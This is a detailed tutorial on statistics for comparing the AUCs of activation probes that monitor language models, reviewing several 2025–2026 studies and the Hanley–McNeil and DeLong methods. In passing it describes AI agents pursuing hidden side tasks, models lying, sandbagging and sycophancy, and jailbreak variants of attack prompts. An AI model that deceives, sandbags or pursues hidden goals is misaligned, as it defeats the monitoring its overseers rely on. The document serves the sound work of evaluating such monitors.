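# Comparing the AUCs of Safety Probes: Statistical Methods and Reporting

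## What does a probe's AUC measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while turning input text into output text. Safety researchers use probes to detect deception, sabotage, or requests for help with a cyberattack. A probe is one kind of *monitor*, which is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations for unsafe behaviour. The main alternative, a second language model that reads the text, takes far more compute, because a probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models.

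Researchers usually rank probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the gaps between probes can be small. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to catch AI agents that pursue a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Whether a gap of 0.01 is evidence that one monitor is better depends on what the AUC estimates and how much it would change if someone repeated the study. Radiologists were asking the same question about scanners by the early 1980s, and most of the statistical methods for comparing AUCs come from medicine. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, later recommended that machine learning researchers use AUC instead of accuracy.

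### From activations to a score

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each of its layers it computes a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. Since a response has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for reducing the token scores to one score. The simplest rule is to average them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define this "mean pooled" linear probe as

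score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, and w·xⱼ is the sum of products just described. Training means finding weights w that give high scores to the positive training examples (deceptive responses, say) and low scores to the negative ones. Most researchers do this with logistic regression.

Suppose the vectors held only two numbers each, the weights were (2, −1), and a three-token response had activations (3, 1), (4, 0) and (1, 2). The token scores are 5, 8 and 0. Averaging them gives the response a score of 4.33, taking the maximum gives 8, and using only the last token gives 0. The pooling rule is therefore part of the probe, and changing it can change the AUC a lot. No single rule seems to be best. When McKenzie and colleagues tested several on conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, the last-token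 rule consistently did poorly. But Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found the last token substantially better than an average over normalized activations.

### The ROC curve and the ranking interpretation

To act on the scores, a developer picks a threshold and flags every response that scores above it. The *true positive rate* is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags. Here are the scores that two probes, A and B, give to the same eight responses, four deceptive (P1 to P4) and four honest (N1 to N4):

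| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probe B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At a threshold of 4.5, probes A and B each flag three of the four deceptive responses and one of the four honest ones, so comparing them only at that threshold would show no difference.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. With the threshold above 9, probe A flags nothing, so its curve starts at the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past 9 and 8 flags two positives, which raises the curve to a height of 0.5. Lowering it past 7 flags an honest response, which moves the curve right by 0.25. The positives at 6 and 4 raise the curve to a height of 1, where it stays as the last three negatives extend it to the right-hand edge.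 The area under the curve is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. The area under probe B's curve consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 0.75.

Each of those columns belongs to one negative example, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The area is the average height, so the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It can therefore be computed by counting pairs, without drawing the curve. Four positives and four negatives make 16 pairs. For probe A, the positives scoring 9 and 8 each rank above all four negatives, and those scoring 6 and 4 each rank above three, so the AUC is 14/16. For probe B, the positives rank above 4, 3, 3 and 2 negatives, so the AUC is 12/16.

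Statisticians knew the pair count long before anyone applied it to ROC curves. It is U, the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test (also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), and

AUC = U / (n₊ × n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. There is a shortcut for large test sets: rank all the scores from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the positives, and subtract n₊(n₊ + 1)/2. Probe A's positives have ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 24, and 24 − 10 = 14. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this equivalence to radiologists. They stressed that it needs no assumption about the shape of the two score distributions.

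Because only the order of the scores matters, doubling every score, or squeezing them all into the range from 0 to 1, leaves the AUC alone. So does changing the proportion of positives in the test set, provided that the new examples resemble the old ones. A probe that ranks at random has a true AUC of 0.5, and a probe can do worse than that. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured an AUC of 0.374 for a standard deception probe on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In about 63% of pairs, then, the honest response got the higher score. (Reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.374 into 0.626, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that the sign was wrong.)

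Because AUC averages over all thresholds, it can also be high for a probe that performs poorly at the thresholds a developer would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 that caught only 56.8% of positives at a threshold set for a 2% false positive rate.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Probe A's AUC of 0.875 is an estimate from eight responses. The probe's *true* AUC is the value it would have on an unlimited supply of responses of the same kind. Another eight responses would have given another estimate, and the *standard error* measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample.

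Hanley and McNeil analyzed one radiologist's ratings of 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". With 51 abnormal and 58 normal images, the AUC was 0.893 and the standard error was 0.032. The images make 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image, but these pairs aren't independent. Each image appears in dozens of pairs, so an unusually easy or hard image shifts all of them together. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.006, which is more than five times too small. The number of images in each class limits the precision, and the smaller class usually limits it most.

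A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true AUC. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.83 to 0.96. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true AUC. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*. If a method for building 95% intervals has a coverage of only 85%, its intervals are too narrow or off-centre, and people who rely on them will be overconfident.

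A *null hypothesis* is a claim, typically that there is no effect, that a test is meant to reject. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. With only eight responses, we can calculate it by hand. For probe A, the null hypothesis is that its scores are unrelated to deception. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to the positives, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Four of them give an AUC of 14/16 or higher, and another four give 2/16 or lower, which is just as extreme in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or about 0.11. For probe B it is 24/70, or about 0.34. At the customary cutoff of 0.05, neither result shows that the probe beats chance.

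These p-values also don't compare the probes with each other. That comparison requires a test, such as DeLong's, whose null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true AUC and which accounts for both probes having scored the same responses. Medical papers routinely report p-values that test each AUC separately. *Exploration of Blood Lipoprotein and Lipid Fraction Profiles in Healthy Subjects*, for example, gives each AUC the p-value of its Mann-Whitney test, whose null hypothesis is an AUC of 0.5.

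An interval gives the same information and more. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) scores responses by the model's confidence instead of its activations. One of its AUCs is 0.600, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.696, from a test with only 27 positive responses. These data are compatible both with a score that performs at chance and with one that is informative but mediocre.

### What could have come out differently

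A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the study were repeated, and researchers can choose what changes between repetitions. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of random variation in comparisons of learning algorithms: which test data were sampled, which training data were sampled, randomness inside the algorithm, and errors in the labels. Probe studies add at least two more, the templates used to make the test examples and the analyst's choices.

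Textbook formulas cover the variation that comes from the draw of *test examples*. An analyst keeps the trained probe fixed and asks how its AUC would change with other examples from the same source. This is *fixed-probe inference*, and its conclusions apply to that particular probe and to examples like those in the test set. The AUC of a deterministic monitor has this uncertainty too. McKenzie and colleagues based the error bars for their probes on three training runs each, and gave prompted language models no error bars because they considered prompting deterministic. But the language models' AUCs would have been different on other test conversations, and the probes' error bars also leave out this variation.

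Many test examples come from shared *templates*, fixed texts or scenarios from which researchers make many examples by changing details. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 SHADE-Arena episodes from 14 scenarios. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each of their factual questions. Examples that share a template, prompt, scenario or trajectory form a *cluster*, and they tend to be easy or hard together. Resampling episodes within the 14 scenarios supports a conclusion about more episodes of those scenarios. To draw a conclusion about new scenarios, the analyst has to treat the 14 as a small sample from a larger population.

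*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the exact questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the broader set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

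*Training data and seeds* matter when the claim is about a method. (A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights of a probe.) Dietterich contrasted a firm that builds one finished classifier into a blood-cell analyser with a firm that sells an email program that keeps relearning what junk mail looks like. The first firm needs to know how good its classifier is, and the second how good its learning algorithm is. A developer about to deploy one trained probe is in the same position as the first firm. A researcher who recommends a type of probe to other laboratories, which will train their own, is in the same position as the second, and has to retrain the probe several times to learn how much the results vary.

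That variation can be considerable. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling, random initialization and the choice of training settings all markedly affect benchmark results. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes on 100 seeds and warn that individual seeds can differ substantially. In their experiments on the amount of training data, Hollinsworth and colleagues combined redrawn training rows and resampled test episodes in a single interval, which comes closer to supporting a claim about a method.

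A probe's AUC also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which layer to read, how to pool the tokens and what training prompts to write. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different configurations and measured how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained. The pair of honest and dishonest instructions used in training accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the set of training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. These percentages depend on the range of options tried. The researchers could draw on 57 instruction pairs but tried only three layers, and the layer might well have explained more if they had tried a wider range.

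Analysts don't draw layers or prompts at random from a population, so a standard error for them makes little sense. An analyst can repeat the whole search, however. If she tried 50 configurations and reported the best AUC, her claim should be about the procedure of trying 50 and keeping the best. An interval computed only for the best configuration leaves out the uncertainty from that search.

### The vocabulary of medical testing

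The medical literature has its own names for all this. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 studies in which several radiologists interpreted the same set of images. The terms carry over to probes roughly as follows:

| Medical term | In a radiology study | In a probe study |
|---|---|---|
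| Index test | The imaging method under evaluation | The probe under evaluation |
| Reference standard | The procedure that decides who has the disease, such as a tissue sample | The procedure that decides each example's true label |
| Patient | A person, who may have several lesions | A test example, or a template or episode that yields several |
| Reader | A radiologist who interprets the images | One training run of the probe |
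| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients that the test detects | True positive rate |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients that the test clears | 1 minus the false positive rate |

The reference standard may be unreliable in both fields. For probes, it is often another language model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort responses into honest, ambiguous and deceptive. McKenzie and colleagues also had GPT-4o label their test conversations, checked some of the labels by hand, and discarded the ambiguous cases, which probably makes the test easier than real traffic. Tillman and Mossing had experts label their harassment and violence examples. A larger test set does not correct for a biased labeller. Random labelling errors pull the AUC towards 0.5, but if the labeller and the probe both react to the same suspicious-sounding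 words, their shared mistakes will raise it.

Of the terms in the analogy with radiology, "reader" fits probes least well. Radiologists differ in skill, so results cluster by reader as well as by patient, and a study with one reader provides little evidence about how the scanner would perform with others. Similarly, a single training run provides little evidence about how a probe method would perform in other runs. But a radiologist can read images of the same patients from two scanners with the same skill, whereas each training run belongs to only one probe method, even if two methods use the same seed.

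## How do probe studies report and compare AUCs?

Probe studies often report one AUC per probe and compare the numbers by eye. Ten evaluations from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range of practice. Each used probes trained on a language model's activations and measured their AUCs for some unsafe or unreliable behaviour. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

Five of the ten studies compared several kinds of detector on shared test sets. Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, compared ways of probing GPT-4o for harassment, violence and wrong answers. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language-model monitors on high-stakes conversations, and Kramár and colleagues made the same comparison on requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built five probes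 for each of deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's score through a model's written reasoning to predict harmful answers and mathematical errors.

| | Tillman and Mossing | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Bajwa and Poesio | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
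|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives / negatives per test set | 149/373 to 1,013/1,017 | 43/43 to 1,492/1,492 | 320 to 17,108 attacks; 812 and 33,132 harmless prompts | 27/27 to 1,492/1,492 | No counts in the dataset descriptions |
| Templates or scenarios | About 6,000 questions behind 10,000 factual answers | No count | Jailbreak prompts reuse the short attack prompts | 27 and 371 scenarios for deception, two examples each | No count |
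| Error bars | None | 95%, from three training runs | 95%, by different methods for probes and language models | Bootstrap 95% interval for each AUC | Bootstrap standard error for each AUC |
| Unit that varies | None | Training runs | Seeds for probes, test examples for language models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Test of a difference | None | None | Yes, for a weighted error, across seeds | None | Yes, pooled over 49 comparisons |
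| Choice of layer | Sweep, then 75% of model depth | Cross-validation on training data | Middle layer | Cross-validation on training data | Combines 12 to 14 layers |
| Choice of probe | Compares all | Highest mean AUC on development data | Lowest validation error among 100 seeds | Compares all | Best of three classifiers |
| Correction for multiple tests | None | None | None | None | One pooled test instead of 49 |

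(A *bootstrap* draws many new samples of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. *Cross-validation* splits the training data into parts, usually five, and scores each part with a probe trained on the others.)

### AUCs without intervals

Tillman and Mossing tested two ways of improving on an ordinary probe. In "prompted probing", they added a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probed the activations that followed. The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Every method scored the same test examples, so the researchers had the data to test the differences between methods. They also kept all five answers to each factual question together in either the training or the test data.

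But they describe no confidence intervals or tests. They plot AUC against the number of training examples and conclude that prompted probing is "broadly the most data-efficient technique". The missing intervals matter more if the gaps between methods are small. Their harassment test set has 149 positives and 373 negatives. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.95, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.013 here, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.025 to either side. Two methods could differ by 0.02 on these examples and rank in the opposite order on another 522. The order might hold, though, if the same examples are hard for both methods, because the difference between their AUCs is then more stable than either AUC. For their experiments on generalization, they divided the test set into English and non-English passages or into conversations and other text, which leaves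 even fewer positives in each part.

Extra decimal places can make a ranking look firmer than it is. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues compare probe designs on public classification datasets, with 100 seeds per design. Their table gives a median AUC of 0.9834 for an attention probe, which learns how much weight to put on each token, and 0.9833 for a design found by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs. The accompanying text instead puts the AlphaEvolve design first and gives both medians as 0.975. It makes little difference which version is right, because the gap between the designs is negligible in both.

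More worryingly, the same appendix reports that the researchers' own linear probe had a median AUC of only 0.814, while linear probes trained with logistic regression had reached 0.944 in earlier work on the same datasets. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes, and they used the stronger result as their baseline. If they had used their own linear probe instead, every new design's advantage over the baseline would have looked about 0.13 larger, and confidence intervals would not have shown that the baseline was weak.

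*AgentDecept* discusses its probe for false statements and a detector that also covers concealment and evasive answers, which has a lower AUC of 0.943. That discussion gives no interval for either AUC. Even with intervals, the AUCs wouldn't allow a fair comparison of the two probes, because their positive examples differ.

### Error bars from repeated training

McKenzie and colleagues left the variation between test examples out of their error bars. This matters more than one might expect with 6,461 test conversations in total, because their main result is a mean AUC over six test sets of very different sizes. The largest has 2,984 conversations, and the smallest, a collection of doctor-patient dialogues called MTS Dialog, has 86. If a probe had a true AUC of 0.91 on every set, about the mean they report, the standard error would be roughly 0.006 on the largest set and 0.033 on the smallest.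 The smallest set would then contribute about two thirds of the sampling variance of a simple average.

A mean across datasets can also hide reversals. Two of the six datasets, Aya Redteaming and Mental Health, were not used to develop the probes. The probes clearly beat every language-model monitor on Aya Redteaming except those built on Llama-3.3-70B, but they did worse than nearly all the monitors on Mental Health, and the researchers say they don't know why. With two surprising results in opposite directions among only six datasets, the mean over another six could easily be different.

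The researchers conclude that probes perform comparably to medium-sized language models. Overlapping error bars are weak evidence for that, because error bars also overlap when a study is too small to tell two detectors apart. To show that two detectors are about equally good, researchers have to state the largest difference they would ignore and show that an interval for the difference lies within that margin.

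Kramár and colleagues give the fullest account of uncertainty among the five, though mostly for a metric other than AUC. They set a threshold for each probe and compute

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where each e is the error rate on one test set and each w is its weight. Missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50. False alarms on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, have a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore costs as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

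They originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it because the original weights led to very high rates of missed attacks. They publish the results for both versions. With the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a monitor, has the lowest weighted error of all the classifiers. With the original weights, it comes eighth, behind six probes and a larger Gemini model. Having both tables is very useful because confidence intervals don't cover this kind of choice.

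To compare two probe designs, they trained each with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data. They then estimated how often design A's chosen seed would beat design B's on the test data if they repeated the whole procedure with new seeds. They call this frequency a "bootstrap probability" and treat values above 0.95 as significant. The design they selected for further experiments beat both linear baselines in every resample, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so they don't claim to have found a single best probe.

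This is a real test of a difference, and it accounts for the search over seeds, which most studies ignore. However, the researchers compared their three leading designs with four baselines, making twelve comparisons, without correcting for multiple tests. They call all three designs significantly better than every baseline, although they report the frequency for one comparison only as "more than 0.91". More importantly, the test examples stay the same in every resample, so even a frequency of 0.99, which is strong evidence about what would happen with other seeds, provides no information about other attack prompts.

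Their error bars have the same limitation. An ordinary bootstrap over seeds works badly when only the best seed counts, because that seed appears in about 63% of resamples. The researchers therefore smoothed the 100 pairs of validation and test errors into a continuous distribution, drew 20,000 new sets of 100 seeds from it, and recorded the test error of the best seed in each set. For their prompted language models, which have no seeds, they used the standard variance of an error rate, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the error rate and n is the number of test examples.

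As a result, one figure contains two kinds of error bar. A probe's bar shows how much its error would change with different seeds, and a language model's bar shows how much its error would change with different test examples. The appendix explains this, but readers still can't compare a probe with a language model by checking whether their bars overlap, because each bar leaves out the variation that the other includes. For example, the probe's error would also change with different test examples, but its bar doesn't show that.

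The formula p(1 − p)/n also assumes that test examples are independent. The researchers made their 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of known tricks to the short attack prompts, of which they list only 918 in the test data. If all versions of a prompt succeeded or failed together, the true standard error would be more than four times what the formula implies. Some test sets are much smaller. The researchers don't list a sample size for the hard negatives, but every error rate on the multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 of these conversations. A single conversation changes the error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

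### Separate intervals for each probe

Bajwa and Poesio do measure the variation from test examples. They give each AUC its own bootstrap interval, for two ways of finding a probe's direction. One is logistic regression. The other, "mass-mean", simply takes the difference between the average activations of the positives and the negatives. They combined these with different pooling rules to make five probes. These are the two best probes on each test set that differed from the training data:

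| Test set | Highest AUC (95% interval) | Second highest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liar (deception) | Mass-mean, all tokens: 0.992 (0.97 to 1.00) | Logistic, attention: 0.989 (0.97 to 1.00) |
| Roleplaying (deception) | Logistic, all tokens: 0.706 (0.67 to 0.74) | Mass-mean, last token: 0.669 (0.63 to 0.71) |
| Anthropic-HH (high stakes) | Logistic, all tokens: 0.774 (0.76 to 0.79) | Logistic, attention: 0.755 (0.74 to 0.77) |
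| Math (sycophancy) | Mass-mean, last token: 0.879 (0.86 to 0.90) | Logistic, attention: 0.861 (0.84 to 0.88) |

They conclude that logistic regression detects deception and high-stakes conversations best, and that mass-mean detects sycophancy best. The published intervals overlap in every row, so they can't settle whether these conclusions are right. All five probes scored the same examples, so an unusually easy example tends to raise all of their AUCs together. A test that accounts for this might show a clear difference even where the separate intervals overlap. They have released their code and data, so anyone could run that test.

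The conclusion about deception also depends on how they combined the two deception sets. Mass-mean did better on AI Liar, and logistic regression did better on Roleplaying. They pooled the examples, and 742 of the 796 came from Roleplaying.

Bajwa and Poesio don't say whether they resampled single examples or whole scenarios. Each deception scenario produced one honest and one deceptive example, so their scores are probably related. Treating the two as independent can make an interval too narrow, but it can also make it too wide, for instance when a scenario raises both scores by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged.

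Three of their deception probes had an AUC of 1.000, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, on held-out facts of the same kind as the training data. They had held out a fifth of 306 facts, or about 61 pairs. A bootstrap only resamples the test examples, so if no positive ranks below a negative, no resample can contain a ranking mistake, although a new sample of facts could. The authors were more cautious about detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, which they left out for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives.

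Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a bootstrap standard error for each AUC, and some of their gaps are so large that the method of comparison hardly matters. They tested three ways of reading a probe's score on 28 combinations of model and training data. In all 28, reading only the last token gave a lower AUC than taking the maximum over all tokens, by 0.205 on average. The maximum beat the average over tokens by only 0.011, and in 18 of the 28 combinations. Even if the combinations were independent, 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. The researchers chose the maximum because it separated the scores of harmful and harmless responses more cleanly, rather than for its AUC.

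Their main claim is that a classifier trained on the whole trajectory of scores helps most where an ordinary probe does badly. The trajectory classifier added 0.217 to the AUC on average in the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data, out of 112, where the ordinary probe's AUC was below 0.70. They also found that this gain correlated with the ordinary probe's AUC at −0.93 and −0.89 on two sets of mathematics problems.

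The correlation between the old AUC and the gain is partly arithmetic, because the gain is the new AUC minus the old one. If the trajectory classifier had the same AUC in every case, the correlation would be −1. Many of the gains are clearly real. On one dataset, for example, the AUC for a Gemma model rose from 0.307 to 0.802, with standard errors of 0.045 and 0.030. But the correlation adds little evidence beyond the gains themselves.

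### Choosing the layer and the probe

Researchers usually try many layers, and the highest of many AUCs tends to be partly luck. They can keep that luck out of the final result by choosing the layer on data they don't use for testing. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on synthetic training data, and mention that layer 30 did slightly better in a later run. They then picked the attention probe because it had the highest mean AUC on development data. They disclose that another design did slightly better on the test sets, which often happens when researchers choose without looking at test results.

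Bajwa and Poesio also used cross-validation on training data, and kept both members of each matched pair in the same fold. However, they used a mass-mean probe to choose every layer and then tested all five probes at those layers, which they note gives mass-mean a mild advantage.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used the earliest layer with the highest AUC on validation data. Its new probe reached an AUC of 0.98, where most earlier probes had between 0.86 and 0.94. On a harder variant of the test, some of the earlier probes fell below 0.5. A p-value is unnecessary for a gap this large, but the tests may not have been neutral, because the researchers had trained their own probe to ignore the kind of misleading cues that the tests contained.

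Other layer choices are harder to assess. Tillman and Mossing measured AUC at several depths and used a layer 75% of the way through the model for all their other experiments. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they compared layers on the test examples, their later AUCs on those examples are a little too high. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* took its layer from an earlier study, where that layer had the highest AUC across domains. This avoids a new search, but the AUCs could still be too high if the earlier study used the same test examples.

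*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried different layers and different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and reported the best configuration for each model. The best result may owe more to a lucky choice of instructions than to a lucky choice of layer, because the instructions mattered so much in the experiments of Natarajan and colleagues.

Selection can also favor one of the methods being compared. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for factual errors with a much simpler detector, the confidence a language model assigns to its own output. The probe's AUC was the best over five token positions, at the optimal layer, while the confidence score was computed only one way. Confidence still had the higher AUC for most of the larger models, by as much as 0.157, and this result is stronger because the selection favored the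 probe. For the small model Pythia-160M, the probe's AUC was higher by 0.008 (0.583 against 0.575), a gap small enough that selection alone could explain it.

### Testing the difference itself

Chrabąszcz and colleagues report one direct test of a difference in AUC. They trained the trajectory classifier on six of the seven categories in a mathematics benchmark, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for every category and for seven language models. The trajectory classifier beat the ordinary probe in 38 of the 49 cases. The researchers combined the cases with a random-effects model, which estimates an average gain while allowing the true gain to vary from case to case. The average gain in AUC was 0.063 (p = 0.002). Using one pooled test avoids the added risk of false positives from running 49 separate tests. But all seven models used the same benchmark, so the 49 cases aren't independent,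 and a p-value that ignored this would be too small. In a smaller analysis of responses whose harmfulness didn't match the model's written reasoning, the trajectory classifier was ahead in 6 of 8 cases, which the researchers report was not significant.

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 went further by fixing the comparison in advance. Its author had found that probes trained on role-play ranked examples of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) the wrong way round, and suspected that the format of the responses was partly responsible. After exploring this idea on two language models, the author froze the protocol, including the main measurement, and ran it on a third model, Llama-3.2-3B.

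The study measured how much each probe's AUC changed when a fixed sentence replaced each response. The AUC rose by 0.207 for the probe that averaged over all tokens and fell by 0.192 for the one that averaged over the last four. The difference between these changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples used the same draw of 912 examples for all four AUCs, so an easy or hard example affected them together. The third model wasn't a completely fresh test, because the author had used it in the earlier study. The bootstrap also kept the trained probes fixed, and the author notes that retraining them on other examples or with another seed might change the result.

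## How are two probes compared on the same examples?

In a *paired design*, such as the forum experiment just described, both probes score the same test examples. To test whether probes A and B have the same true AUC, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their measured AUCs. The square of a standard error is a variance, and for any two estimates

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

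The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the two AUCs tend to be too high or too low together across test sets, and zero if the probes score independent test sets.

When two probes are tested on the same examples, the covariance between their AUCs is usually positive. If a test set happens to contain several unusually blatant lies, both probes will look better than they are, and much of that error cancels when we subtract one AUC from the other. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a manual page for a statistics program, makes the same point about patients who are difficult to classify. An analyst who ignores the covariance gets a standard error that is too large and may miss a real difference.

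If each AUC has a standard error of s and the correlation between them is r, the formula simplifies to

SE(A − B) = s × √(2(1 − r))

A correlation of 0.8 therefore makes the standard error less than half what it would be with separate test sets. The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one monitor does well on clumsy lies and badly on subtle ones, and another does the reverse. A test set with too many clumsy lies would then raise one AUC and lower the other, and ignoring the pairing would make the difference look more certain than it is.

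### Hanley and McNeil's method

The 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil gives this formula for the standard error of one AUC:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

Here θ is the AUC. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If all positive-negative pairs were independent, only the first term would remain. The other two terms account for pairs that share a negative or a positive.

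Q₁ and Q₂ can be computed from the data by counting. For a planned study, the paper suggests approximating them as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which is exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. Normal and gamma distributions gave similar standard errors, so the AUC and the two sample sizes are nearly enough to predict a study's precision.

With these approximations, Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, requires 176 patients with the disease and 176 without for each scanner. They warned that these numbers don't apply when both scanners examine the same patients, because a paired analysis is much more powerful. With a correlation of 0.5 between the AUCs, about half as many patients would be enough.

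Their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), showed how to estimate the correlation. The analyst correlates A's scores with B's scores, once among the positives and once among the negatives, and averages the two results. A printed table then converts this average, together with the average of the two AUCs, into r, the correlation between the AUCs. The test statistic is

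z = (AUC of A − AUC of B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. The table rests on the assumption that the scores in each class follow normal distributions. That was a reasonable price for avoiding a computer in 1983, but the scores of a probe can have long tails or several clusters, and nobody needs the table now.

### The DeLong test

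DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed the assumption about distributions by estimating the variances and the covariance directly from the ranking of the examples. Their method is now the usual way to compare two AUCs. It starts by giving each example a *placement value*. For a positive, this is the share of negatives it outscores, and for a negative it is the share of positives that outscore it, with ties counting half. These are the placement values for the eight responses from the first section, where probe A had an AUC of 0.875 and probe B had 0.75:

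| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A − B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For example, Probe A gives P3 a score of 6, which is higher than the scores of three of the four negatives. A computer can find placement values from ranks without comparing every pair. P3 has rank 5 among all eight responses and rank 2 among the positives, so 5 − 2 = 3 negatives score below it.

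The average placement value of the positives is the AUC, and so is the average placement value of the negatives. If a new sample happened to include more positives with high placement values, the AUC would rise, and the same goes for negatives. In a large sample, the error in the AUC is almost exactly the sum of two ordinary sampling errors, one from the draw of positives and one from the draw of negatives. Those draws are independent of each other, so their variances add up:

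Var(AUC) ≈ s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋

where s₊² and s₋² are the sample variances of the placement values of the positives and the negatives. (A sample variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by the number of examples minus one.)

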